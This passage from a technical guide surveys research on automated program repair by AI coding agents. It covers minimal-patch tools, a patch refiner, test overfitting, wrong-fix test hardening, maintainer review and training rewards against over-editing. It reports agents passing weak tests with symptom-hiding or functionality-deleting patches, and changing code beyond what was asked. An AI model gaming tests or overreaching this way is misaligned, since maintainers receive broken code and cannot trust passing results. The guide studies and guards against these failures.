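Trimming can only shorten an existing repair. If an agent fixes a crash with a 20-line workaround, delta debugging won't find a one-operator change elsewhere that would have been enough. *DirectFix* (Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, 2015) made the size of the change part of the search for a repair.

DirectFix translates the program and its tests into logical conditions and gives them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy such conditions. The mandatory conditions describe what each operator does and what result each test expects, while the optional ones describe how the original expressions fit together. The solver looks for the largest set of optional conditions that can be satisfied along with all the mandatory ones.

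In the shop's shipping function, which has the faulty check `total > 50`, the optional conditions are that `total` and `50` are the inputs of `>` and that the output of `>` decides whether shipping is free. These can't all hold if an order of exactly 50 euros has to ship free. The solver can disconnect `>` and connect `>=` in its place, leaving the rest of the function unchanged. It finds the fault and the repair in the same step, without listing every possible patch.

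The smallest repair still depends on the tests. If they don't include the 20-euro order, changing `return 5` to `return 0` is just as small and also passes. Even when they do include it, `total > 20` would pass. Mechtaev and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can't be expected to find the right constant without a specification, although its suggestion may show where the bug is.

In a test on 98 faulty versions of small C programs, DirectFix repaired 59%, and 56% of those repairs were equivalent to the known correct version. The table compares DirectFix with SemFix, an earlier tool that builds repairs with a solver but doesn't prioritize small ones, on the bugs that both tools repaired. Size is the number of nodes added to or removed from the syntax tree, so replacing one operator counts as two.

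| | DirectFix | SemFix |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the correct version | 53% | 17% |
| Changes the same lines as the correct version | 95% | 46% |
| Average size of the repair | 2.31 | 6.36 |
| Repairs that broke behaviour checked by other tests (about 40 examined) | 14 | 24 |

For the last row, the researchers gave the tools at most 50 tests and then ran each program's much larger test suite. The result supports the idea that small repairs are safer, especially because the two tools otherwise work similarly. But about a third of DirectFix's repairs still broke something.

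DirectFix was also slow, averaging 3 minutes and 20 seconds on a 135-line program, compared with 9 seconds for SemFix. For the larger programs, the researchers had to tell both tools which functions to suspect. The main obstacle was the conditions, which describe every expression in the program and its relation to the others, so they become longer and more complex as the program grows.

*Angelix* (Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury) keeps the preference for small changes but drops the description of the whole program. It picks a few suspicious expressions and works out what values they need for each test to pass. In the shipping function, the condition has to be true for orders of 50 and 80 euros and false for an order of 20. The tool records these required values and the values of the variables at that point, then looks for the expression closest to the original that produces the required values.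 The size of this record doesn't depend on the size of the program.

This was enough to repair bugs in Wireshark, a network analysis program with 2.8 million lines of code. On 82 defects from five large programs in GenProg's collection, Angelix repaired 28, compared with 31 for SPR and 11 for GenProg. Each repair took 32 minutes on average. The researchers gave Angelix the names of the source files that contained the bugs, as earlier studies had done for other tools.

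Ten of Angelix's 28 repairs were equivalent to the developers' fixes, about the same proportion as SPR's 11 out of 31. Angelix deleted functionality less often, in 21% of its repairs compared with 42% of SPR's. For one bug in the image library libtiff, SPR disabled a block of code by adding a condition that is never true, much like patch B. Angelix changed a 1 to a 2 in the existing condition, the same change the developers made.

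Even so, six of Angelix's repairs removed functionality. Angelix places `if (1)` in front of some statements before it starts, so it can delete a statement by changing the 1 to a 0. It can't add new statements or variables, so it can't make many of the repairs a language model could write.

### Training a model to shorten patches

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) consider delta debugging impractical for large-scale repair because it reruns the tests so many times. Their system, RECAP, uses a second model to rewrite a finished patch in one pass. RECAP can be added to an existing repair system without retraining the model that writes the patches.

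They first measured how much there was to trim, using 28 submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. For the median submission, successful patches changed 122% more lines than the developers' patches. Some of the extra lines were tests and scripts for reproducing the bug, which were most common in the four submissions with the largest patches.

Leaderboard submissions that explicitly asked the model for small patches produced patches 209% larger than the developers', compared with 191% for submissions without that instruction. The submissions also differed in their models and methods, so this result is consistent with the experiments that changed only the prompt and found that a preservation instruction made edits smaller. Submissions that revised their patches repeatedly produced patches 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% for the rest, but differences in models and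 methods could also explain some of that gap.

RECAP's refiner is a version of Qwen3.5-27B. It receives the issue, the relevant code and the candidate patch, and returns a new patch. The training data consists of 5,540 examples from three sources:

- 1,227 pairs of correct solutions to the same programming problem, one of which keeps more of the original code
- 533 commits that mix a bug fix with other changes, each paired with the fix alone
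- 3,780 examples based on concise developer patches, most of them paired with a longer version written by GPT-5.2. In 328 of them the patch is already concise and the right answer is to leave it alone.

The refiner first learned to imitate the shorter versions, which made it cut too much. On patches from the repair system Moatless, the number of resolved issues fell by 74. A second stage of training taught it to prefer developers' patches to its own longer attempts, and this recovered most of the lost repairs.

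Luo and colleagues then had it rewrite the patches that four repair systems wrote for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The size columns show how many more or fewer lines, on average, the successful patches changed than the developers' patches did.

| System | Resolved before | Resolved after | Size before | Size after | Working repairs broken | Failed repairs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
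| Agentless | 254 | 258 | +18% | −10% | 27 | 31 |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 357 | +691% | +25% | 19 | 43 |
| Moatless | 354 | 350 | +133% | +5% | 28 | 24 |
| OpenHands | 359 | 363 | +127% | −3% | 19 | 23 |

The refiner broke between 5% and 11% of the repairs that had worked, but it also fixed other patches that had failed, so the totals hardly change for three of the four systems. Delta debugging can't fix a failing patch, but it never returns one that fails the tests it was run with.

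The refiner can also shorten code by rewriting it. In one patch, four nearly identical `if` blocks handled four connection settings, and the refiner replaced them with a single loop. Delta debugging could only have kept or dropped parts of the blocks.

A stronger general model was not a good substitute. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortened the same patches, each system lost between 29 and 44 of its resolved issues.

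RECAP can also run the tests on the refined patch and return the original if they fail. With this check, it broke no working repairs, and the four systems resolved between 23 and 42 more issues each. But the check used the benchmark's tests, which determine the score and wouldn't be available to a maintainer. The check is still worth running with an ordinary test suite, but it would miss some repairs that the refinement broke.

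### An independent comparison

Zhan and colleagues built their own version of RECAP to compare with their training method, which rewards models for precise edits. They tested it on 1,205 short programs with single-line faults. An untrained Qwen3.5 model wrote each repair, and a refiner of the same size rewrote it. The table also shows the same models after training with test results as the only reward.

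| Model | Setup | Passes the tests | Edit precision | Average lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 |
| 4B | Untrained, then refined | 38.1% | 59.8% | 2.9 |
| 4B | Trained on test results | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| 9B | Untrained | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 |
| 9B | Untrained, then refined | 47.6% | 66.1% | 2.7 |
| 9B | Trained on test results | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 |

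In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the refiner started from the untrained model's repairs, only 36.5% of which passed. Refining them cut the average edit by about four-fifths and raised the pass rate slightly, to 38.1%. The 55.1% pass rate came from a model that had learned to repair more bugs, and the researchers did not try refining its patches. The comparison therefore doesn't support their view that the gap between 38.1% and 55.1% results from making edits smaller.

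Their version also uses much smaller models than the original. It keeps only the imitation stage of training, because the preference stage brought no improvement in their experiments, although Luo and colleagues had found that stage essential for keeping repairs correct. The comparison therefore confirms that a refiner can make patches much smaller, but it doesn't show how many working repairs the refiner would break if the first model were better.

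## Checking the patch before it is merged

Whatever the size of a patch, a maintainer has to check what it does before merging it.

### Two conditions for a repair

Let *C* be the faulty program, *M* the repaired program and *T* the set of inputs that trigger the fault. A correct repair meets two conditions:

- For every input *x* in *T*, *M*(*x*) is the result that the program's makers intended.
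- For every other input, *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*), unless someone asked for a change.

In the shop's checkout, *T* contains every order with an unknown coupon. All four patches meet the first condition, because these orders now cost the full price. The second condition requires `total([10, 20], "TEN")` to return 27, as it did before the repair. Patches A and D return 27, but B and C return 30. Neither condition limits the length of a patch, so neither gives a reason to prefer A to D.

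Amazon has built a bug-fixing workflow for its coding agent around the same two conditions. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* describes these steps:

1. The agent writes down which inputs trigger the fault, what should happen for them and what must stay the same. It also proposes a cause.
2. The developer checks this description before the agent writes any code.
3. The agent writes tests for the faulty inputs and runs them on the unrepaired program. They should fail in the way the proposed cause predicts. If they don't, the agent looks for another cause.
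4. The agent runs the unrepaired program on other inputs and turns the results into tests.
5. The agent makes the repair and reruns both sets of tests without changing them.

One of the post's examples is a memory leak in RocketMQ, a messaging system. The program stored entries under one key and tried to delete them under another, so it never deleted any. The repair takes one line, but checking that nothing else changed is harder because the same code handles several other kinds of event. The post is a vendor's account of its own product, and it contains worked examples but no measurement of how often the workflow prevents a regression.

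### Comparing the old program with the new one

The old program can supply the expected results for the second condition, so nobody has to work them out by hand. Suppose `old_shop.py` holds the checkout code before the repair and `new_shop.py` holds the patched version. Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test inputs, can then compare the two:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
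import old_shop, new_shop

baskets = st.lists(st.integers(0, 1000))
coupons = st.sampled_from([None, "TEN"])

@given(baskets, coupons)
def test_unchanged(prices, coupon):
    old = old_shop.total(prices, coupon)
    assert new_shop.total(prices, coupon) == old
```

This test passes with patches A and D but fails with B and C. Hypothesis simplifies the failing input to something like a single 1-euro item with the coupon TEN, for which the old program returns 0.9 and the new one returns 1.

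If the test used random text as coupons, it would almost never include TEN and would miss the lost discount. Better sources of inputs are the project's existing tests, logged requests, and the valid values in the program's own tables, such as `RATES`.

Deleted lines need particular attention. Before accepting a deletion, a maintainer can take the tests that passed before the repair, run them on the old program with a coverage tool, which records the lines that run, and check whether they reach each deleted line. In the shop, none of these tests reaches line 3 or line 7, which patch C deletes, so a test with the coupon TEN is needed.

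Goel and colleagues found the same gap when they tried to remove unneeded code from agents' patches automatically. Most of the code they removed by mistake implemented behaviour that neither the project's tests nor the agent's own tests exercised. Asking agents to audit their own patches was a poor substitute for better tests. About two-thirds of the code the agents flagged was unneeded, but they found only 35.5% of the unneeded code, and removing what they flagged broke 1.8% of the working patches.

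Comparison gives the wrong answer when the old behaviour was wrong. When the shop's developers delete the line that dropped the cents, the price of a 12.50-euro basket without a coupon changes from 12 euros to 12.50, and the comparison flags the difference. The guard patch passes because it leaves the price at 12 euros, which is wrong. A maintainer therefore has to explain each difference before deciding whether it is a regression.

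Someone can also define *T* badly. If an agent decides that the fault affects "orders with a coupon" and that the intended result is "no crash", patch B meets both conditions. Kiro's workflow guards against this by having the developer check the definition first.

Comparing return values misses changes in a program's other effects, such as when it no longer saves a record. Kiro's developers acknowledge that performance problems and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of events) are hard to test this way, because the results can vary from run to run.

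### How often patches pass weak tests

Agents often write their own reproduction test from the bug report, since reports seldom come with one. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how far such tests can be trusted. They used one model to write both a patch and a test for each of 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They then ran the developers' hidden tests and the project's regression tests on the patches that passed the model's tests.

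| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Share of these that fail the hidden or regression tests | 21.8% | 33.0% |
| The same share after revising the patches that failed the generated test | 25.5% | 35.9% |

Revision made the problem worse. When 220 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches failed the generated test, the researchers let the model revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. Another 22 patches then passed, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Revision also undid the solutions to two issues. Showing the model only whether the test passed, instead of the test itself, did not clearly help.

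In one example, Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON. The generated test contained only one value, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The revised patch converts each value to JSON and shows an "empty" placeholder if the conversion fails. It passes the generated test, but users can no longer see values that aren't valid JSON. The developers' version still displays them.

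Ahmed and colleagues also showed the models the developers' tests. Among the patches that passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke a regression test. A good test for the reported fault checks that the patch fixes it, but provides little evidence that the rest of the code still works.

These models are old, and the rates would probably be lower with current ones. The study also doesn't separate bad patches from bad tests, and OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict.

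Low test coverage of the changed lines may be a sign that a patch is overfitted. The generated tests ran a median of 100% of the added and deleted lines in Claude's good patches, but less than 80% in the overfitted ones. The averages were closer, at 95% and 90%, so a reviewer could treat low coverage as a reason to examine a patch more closely, but not to reject it.

Benchmarks for editing code on request have a similar weakness. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) searched more than 150 code benchmarks and found only two that tested this skill with instructions written by people. CanItEdit has 105 problems with a median of 13 tests each, and the tests run nearly every line of the files. EDIT-Bench has 108 problems with a median of four tests each, and 14 of the problems have only one test.

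For a typical EDIT-Bench problem, the tests run 40% of the file. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined 39 problems whose tests ran less than three-quarters of the edited lines. They judged, with the help of a language model, that 59% of these test suites would not detect a change outside the part the user wanted edited. In one problem, the model must add dropout, a training technique, to a neural network. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could also change the size of the network's filters and still pass.

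In another problem, the user asked for a new function called `save_table`, and five of the 12 best models also removed the existing `print_table`. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite a 2011 study in which 14.8% to 24.4% of human fixes introduced a regression, and they recommend that benchmarks check what an edit preserves as well as what it adds. CanItEdit's coverage suggests that thorough test suites are practical, at least for short programs.

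### Testing the tests with wrong fixes

A maintainer can check whether a test is strict enough by running it on a repair known to be wrong. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) uses a language model to write such repairs, which fall into four main kinds. The table lists wrong fixes of these kinds for the coupon crash, all of which pass the shop's three original tests.

| Kind of wrong fix | Example in the shop | A test that exposes it |
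|---|---|---|
| Hides the symptom | Skip the discount code for every order (patch B) | A valid coupon still reduces the price |
| Repairs only part of the fault | Fix the checkout but not refunds | A refund with an expired coupon |
| Handles only the tested input | Return the full price if the coupon is "EXPIRED" | A different unknown coupon |
| Substitutes other behaviour | Make `discount` always return 0 | A valid coupon still reduces the price |

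The study calls a test "lax" if it detects the original fault but accepts many wrong fixes, and "rigorous" if it accepts few. A "misaligned" test rejects the developers' own repair. For example, one bug in the mathematics library SymPy left out the brackets around certain denominators, which changed the meaning of the formula. A rigorous test required the exact correct output. A lax test required only that the output differ from the known wrong output, so it also accepted a patch that rearranged the formula and left the faulty check in place.

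To see whether strictness matters, the researchers generated 280 candidate wrong fixes per issue and used them to sort tests from four existing test generators. They then gave each test to a repair agent running GPT-5-mini and compared the agent's success with and without the test.

| Type of test | Number of tests | Fixed without the test | Fixed with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
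| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

All of the benefit came from the rigorous tests. The researchers separated the two upper groups at the median, but rigorous tests also helped more at every other cutoff they tried.

Agents that write the fix and the test together tend to get both wrong on the same issues. Of 433 issues, the fix was wrong for 166 and the test for 120. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong for about 10.6% of issues, but both were wrong for 19.9%, probably because an agent that misunderstands the bug report builds the same misunderstanding into both. In another 80 cases, the test passed with the developers' repair but also with the agent's wrong one, so the agent stopped too early.

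The researchers' repair system, CoHarden, addresses these problems in two stages. The agent first writes a test from the bug report without being allowed to edit the program, so the test can't copy the assumptions of a fix. It then writes a fix and revises the two together for up to five rounds. In each round, a model generates up to 12 wrong variants of the current fix. If more than 20% of them pass the new test but failed the previous one, the test has become weaker, so CoHarden restores the first test and shows the agent which variants passed the weaker one.

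With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden fixed 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.4% when the same agent wrote a fix and a test together in the usual way. The improvement depended on both stages. The rate fell to 62.4% without the test-first stage and to 61.0% without the wrong variants. With Claude Opus 4.5, CoHarden raised the rate from 70.8% to 78.7% and the average cost per issue from $13.99 to $18.07.

The method detects when a revised test has become weaker, but a test can pass this check without becoming stricter. A language model writes the wrong fixes, so they cover only the mistakes it generates. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* tested only Python projects and did not test security patches. A maintainer can still use the idea with little effort by writing one wrong fix by hand. If that fix passes the tests, the tests are too weak to justify approving the patch under review.

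### What human reviewers accept

Maintainers reject many patches that pass a benchmark's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, the research organisation METR (2026) had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches that agents wrote for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The main analysis covers patches that passed the tests. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and METR did not tell them who wrote it.

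The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark.

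The maintainers requested changes for three main reasons: some patches did not properly fix the issue, some changed unrelated code and broke it, and some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The second is overreach by definition, and the third often includes it. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments the way a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on.

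Projects accept far more in everyday use. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 and 567 that the same developers made without it.

| | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged without revision, as a share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| More than one purpose | 39.9% | 12.2% |
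| Median lines added | 48 | 24 |
| Median lines deleted | 7 | 8 |

When developers revised a Claude Code pull request before merging it, 47.7% of the revisions fixed bugs, 29.0% updated documentation, 27.1% restructured code and 23.4% corrected style. A revision could do several of these. The agent's pull requests were longer and mixed more purposes than the others, but they did not need significantly more revision.

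The high acceptance rate is compatible with METR's result, because developers can discard an agent's bad attempts before opening a pull request, and pull requests can be merged without anyone examining them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that in projects that accepted nearly all of agents' fixes for slow code, 97% of the merged fixes by OpenAI's Codex had no third-party review. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), about three-quarters of accepted agent pull requests were merged unmodified, which may mean that the patches were good or that nobody read them. Core developers, who know a project best, modified 28.3% of the ones they accepted, compared with 23.5% for peripheral developers.

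Reviewers remove some unneeded code. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) tracked 12,343 functions that agents had added in merged Python pull requests. Developers deleted 2.6% of them before the merge. Three-quarters of the pull requests had no revisions, and in the rest developers deleted 9.9% of the added functions. Some of those deletions reflect a change of plan rather than a fault in the code.

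The researchers also trained a program to predict which functions developers would delete. It identified 82.5% of the deleted functions, but only about one in 20 of the functions it flagged was deleted. GPT-4o identified 2.6%. It predicted that one of the deleted functions would be kept because the code was readable and followed good practice. A reviewer, human or machine, has to check separately whether the project needs the code.

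### A review list

The median Claude Code pull request deleted seven lines and added 48, so reading the deletions first takes little time. It also covers the part of the diff where tests are least likely to help. For the repair in the `repair` folder, this command prints the deleted lines and the names of their files:

```sh
git -C repair diff -U0 main | grep '^-'
```

1. **Read every deleted line.** Say what each one did. Include deleted tests, checks and settings.
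2. **Find a test for each deletion.** The test must have passed on the old program, run the deleted line and checked its result. If there isn't one, write it before accepting the deletion.
3. **Look for code that the patch disables without deleting.** Signs include a condition that is always true or false, an early `return`, an error handler that catches everything, and a new check that rejects input the program used to accept.
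4. **Read the changes to tests.** A patch may skip a test, loosen it or replace the expected value. Ask for a reason each time.
5. **Reproduce the fault on the old program, then run the same input on the new one.** Try a second input of the same kind, such as another unknown coupon, and search for the same fault elsewhere in the project.
6. **Compare the old and new programs on inputs that worked.** Match each difference to something the report asked for, or to an old result that was wrong.
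7. **Try a wrong fix.** Apply a patch that hides the symptom, such as patch B, and run the tests. If they pass, add a test that fails.
8. **Read the added lines.** Ask the agent to take out anything that the repair doesn't need, and to move useful extras into a separate pull request. Then repeat the checks, because the shorter patch is a new patch.
9. **Check the agent's log for actions outside the diff.** Look for deleted files, installed packages and commands that reached a database or another machine.

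## Training models to make smaller repairs

Developers can also train the model to make smaller repairs, whereas prompts, permissions, trimming and review leave the model unchanged. Several research groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, and their methods differ mainly in what they reward.

### What training on tests alone teaches

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its good attempts at a task. For code, the reward usually comes from a test suite. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes several repairs of the same broken program. Each repair scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, so a one-character fix and a 60-line rewrite earn the same score if both pass. Training then makes the model more likely to write repairs like those that scored above the group's average.

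Zhan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B in this way on programs with single-line faults from the Precise Debugging Benchmark (PDB). Once the pass rate began to level off, the model's average edit on the training programs grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. The model also became more likely to change correct code, and the share of 200 bug-free programs it left unchanged fell from 30.8% to 20.5%.

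The next table compares three models before and after this training, on programs not used in training. The last two columns show results on 1,512 correct programs.

| Model | Passes the tests | Edit precision | Average lines edited | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 35.8% → 30.0% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 30.6% → 19.3% | 19.3% → 17.8% |
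| 9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 36.6% → 30.7% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| 27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 49.8% → 43.2% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 31.1% → 26.9% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

After training, the two smaller models made slightly shorter edits to these programs. But training lowered precision at every model size and led the models to change more correct programs. The trained models still broke fewer correct programs, probably because they had become better at writing code that passes tests.

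Zhan and colleagues call the test-only reward the root cause of over-editing. Their experiment shows that this reward can make over-editing worse, but the models already edited 7 to 15 lines per program before this training. The models' developers may have already rewarded them for passing tests, but the experiment cannot establish whether they did.

*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. It counts a repair as precise if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on tests alone to repair Verilog, a language for designing chips. Its pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of precise repairs fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

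In one Python example from Ke and colleagues, a function should round halves away from zero, but the broken version turns 14.5 into 14 and −14.5 into −14. The model trained on tests alone replaced the whole function with one that rounds 14.5 correctly but still turns −14.5 into −14. A model they had trained with a penalty for large edits changed only the two faulty lines, which fixed both cases.

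### Imitating small repairs

Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce examples of good repairs. Zhu, Lim and Kan compared it with three other methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used 4,141 programs, inserting one to ten small faults into each.

- **Supervised training:** the model learns to reproduce the reference repair.
- **Filtered supervised training:** the model writes eight repairs of each program and learns from the three smallest that pass.
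- **Preference training:** the model learns to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the reward combines the test result with a penalty for excess edits.

They tested each version on the fault types from its training and on 20 unfamiliar ones, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. They also measured general programming ability on LiveCodeBench, where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

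| Method | Pass rate, familiar faults | Pass rate, unfamiliar faults | Excess edit distance, unfamiliar faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Filtered supervised | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training mostly taught the model to undo the listed faults. On unfamiliar faults, the model made tiny edits, but more than half of its repairs failed. It also lost nearly half of its general programming ability. Of the three methods that still worked on unfamiliar faults, reinforcement learning produced the smallest edits, and it was the only one that did not lower the model's LiveCodeBench score.

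In a second comparison, where every program had exactly one fault, reinforcement learning reduced the average excess of the model's edits from 0.089 to 0.024. The pass rate stayed about the same, at 74.5% of tasks before training and 75.3% after.

Imitation can work better with different examples and more emphasis on preserving unchanged code. In *PAFT*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,535 pairs of broken and fixed programs. Their method lines up the two versions and marks each token that the model could copy from the broken program. Ordinary supervised training counts mistakes on all tokens of the repair equally, but PAFT counts a mistake on a copyable token twice, so the model learns to keep most of the code.

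Yang and colleagues tested the method on real Java bugs from Defects4J. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the results were:

| Version | Passes on the first attempt | Average edit in passing patches, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.8% | 142.9 |
| Untrained, asked for a minimal change | 8.3% | 148.6 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 6.1% | 93.5 |
| AdaPatcher | 5.9% | 112.4 |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 80.7 |

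PAFT also beat ordinary supervised training on both measures with two other models. Part of the gain came from other changes to the training, such as ordering the examples from small repairs to large ones. With those changes in place, the double weight raised the pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut the average edit from 111 characters to 81. Raising the weight to four brought the pass rate back down to 8.2% and the average edit back up to 107 characters, perhaps because the model learned more about copying and less about repairing.

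Ordinary supervised training did not cause a collapse here. The most likely reason is that the training data was more varied. The examples came from many kinds of programming problems, and their repairs ranged from 1 to 119 changed lines. Zhu, Lim and Kan's model, by contrast, could succeed in training by learning a short list of reversals.

AdaPatcher, the fourth entry in the table, uses one model to mark the faulty lines and a second to repair them. In *Less Is More*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained these models with a method that includes preference training to favour fewer changes. They were partly responding to the failures of step-by-step reasoning. In their tests, a vague diagnosis could lead a model to make needless edits to the wrong lines.

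The two later comparisons with AdaPatcher come from groups with competing methods. In the PAFT experiment, AdaPatcher preserved slightly more of the original lines than PAFT (79.3% against 76.3%) but repaired fewer bugs. Zhu, Lim and Kan tried AdaPatcher's style of preference training without the step that locates the fault. The model passed 71.8% of the unfamiliar tasks with an excess of 0.064, a lower pass rate and a larger excess than they achieved with their own reinforcement learning.

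### Penalising large edits

The reward in Zhu, Lim and Kan's reinforcement learning depends on *e*, the excess edit distance of the repair:

reward = 0.1 − *e* if the repair passes the tests, and −0.2 if it fails

A passing repair earns 0.1 if it is the same size as the reference, 0.05 if its excess is 0.05, and −0.25 if its excess is 0.35. A failing repair earns the same as a passing one with an excess of 0.3, so beyond that point training rewards a broken program more than a long repair that works, although many users would prefer the working one.

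The penalty did not lower the pass rate. When the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, it passed 73.5% of the unfamiliar tasks, with an excess of 0.189. With the penalty, it passed 78.2%, with an excess of 0.050. Training a small set of added weights while keeping the rest of the model frozen worked almost as well. Zhu, Lim and Kan take this as a sign that making small edits is mainly a matter of preference, which a model can learn without acquiring a new skill.

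The preference also carried over to real bugs in another language. On Defects4J bugs that affect a single method, the trained 4-billion-parameter model edited an average of 35.3 tokens instead of 51.9, and its pass rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. A 14-billion-parameter version's edits shrank less, from 40.3 tokens to 34.5.

Ke and colleagues use a gentler penalty in their method, EA-GRPO. It compares each passing repair with the other passing repairs of the same program:

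reward = 1 − 0.05 × σ(*z*) if the repair passes, and 0 if it fails

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the edit is larger than the group's average, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A passing repair therefore earns at least 0.95, however large the edit. In the main setting, the penalty applies only when at least 80% of the group passes, so that the model learns to repair programs before it learns to keep its repairs small.

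The reward uses only the broken program and the model's own attempts, so it doesn't require a reference patch. The training programs were originally correct, though. The model inserted the bugs by writing 32 broken versions of each program, and the researchers kept four that differed as much as possible from each other.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python: passes | Python: precise | Verilog: passes | Verilog: precise |
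|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Trained on tests alone | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| EA-GRPO | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

After training with EA-GRPO, almost every Verilog repair that passed was also precise. The training and test programs came from the same collection, and language models had inserted the bugs in both, which makes this result less surprising. With a smaller model, the share of precise Verilog repairs rose only from 34.1% to 37.4%.

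The strength of the penalty mattered more than the rule for switching it on. With the penalty always on, the 7B model passed 90.7% of the Python tasks and repaired 81.7% precisely, almost the same as in the table. Making the penalty five times as strong lowered the pass rate to 88.8% and the share of precise repairs to 77.9%.

### Rewarding the edits that repair a fault

Zhan and colleagues object to size penalties because a small edit is only slightly more likely to pass the tests than a large one. Their method, PreciseCoder, instead rewards edit precision and bug recall, the scores that PDB uses to credit the lines that repair a fault. Let *T* be 1 if the repair passes the tests and 0 if it fails, *P* its precision and *R* its recall:

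reward = ⅔ × *T* + ⅓ × *F*<sub>1</sub>, where *F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The method sets *R* to 1 for any repair that passes. A passing repair that edits four lines but needed only one of those edits has *P* = 1/4 and *F*<sub>1</sub> = 0.4, and earns a reward of 0.8. A failing repair that edits two lines and fixes one of two faults has *P* = *R* = 1/2 and earns 0.17. During training, the method rescales the two parts of the reward separately within each group of attempts before combining them, but a passing repair still ranks above a failing one.

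This gives the model something to learn from when every attempt in a group passes or every attempt fails. On the same attempts, the test-only reward gave no signal for 65% of the groups, compared with 48% for EA-GRPO and 39% for PreciseCoder.

They trained all three model sizes with PreciseCoder and with their own version of EA-GRPO.

| Model | Method | Passes the tests | Edit precision | Average lines edited | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
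|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% | 18.8% |
| 4B | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B | EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 | 47.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B | PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 27B | EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 | 44.4% | 16.6% |
| 27B | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

Models trained with PreciseCoder or EA-GRPO made far shorter edits than models trained only on tests, and PreciseCoder's pass rates were about as high as with test-only training or slightly higher. PreciseCoder's lead over EA-GRPO is smaller, and at 9B the difference in precision is within the variation between training runs. Its clearest advantage is that it broke fewer correct programs at every model size.

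The 27B model's precision is also well above the 61.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol passes more of the tests. The 27B model was trained on thousands of programs with the same kind of inserted fault, which gives it an advantage on this benchmark.

PreciseCoder's results on SWE-bench Verified are more useful to a maintainer because they come from full projects. The 9B model resolved 25.9% of the issues before training, 28.1% after test-only training, and 32.7% after PreciseCoder's training. The 27B model resolved 70.8%, up from 67.9% before training. Its successful patches changed 42% more lines than the developers' patches, down from 62%. Test-only training also reduced this excess to 47%, which again suggests that test-only training does not always lead to longer patches.

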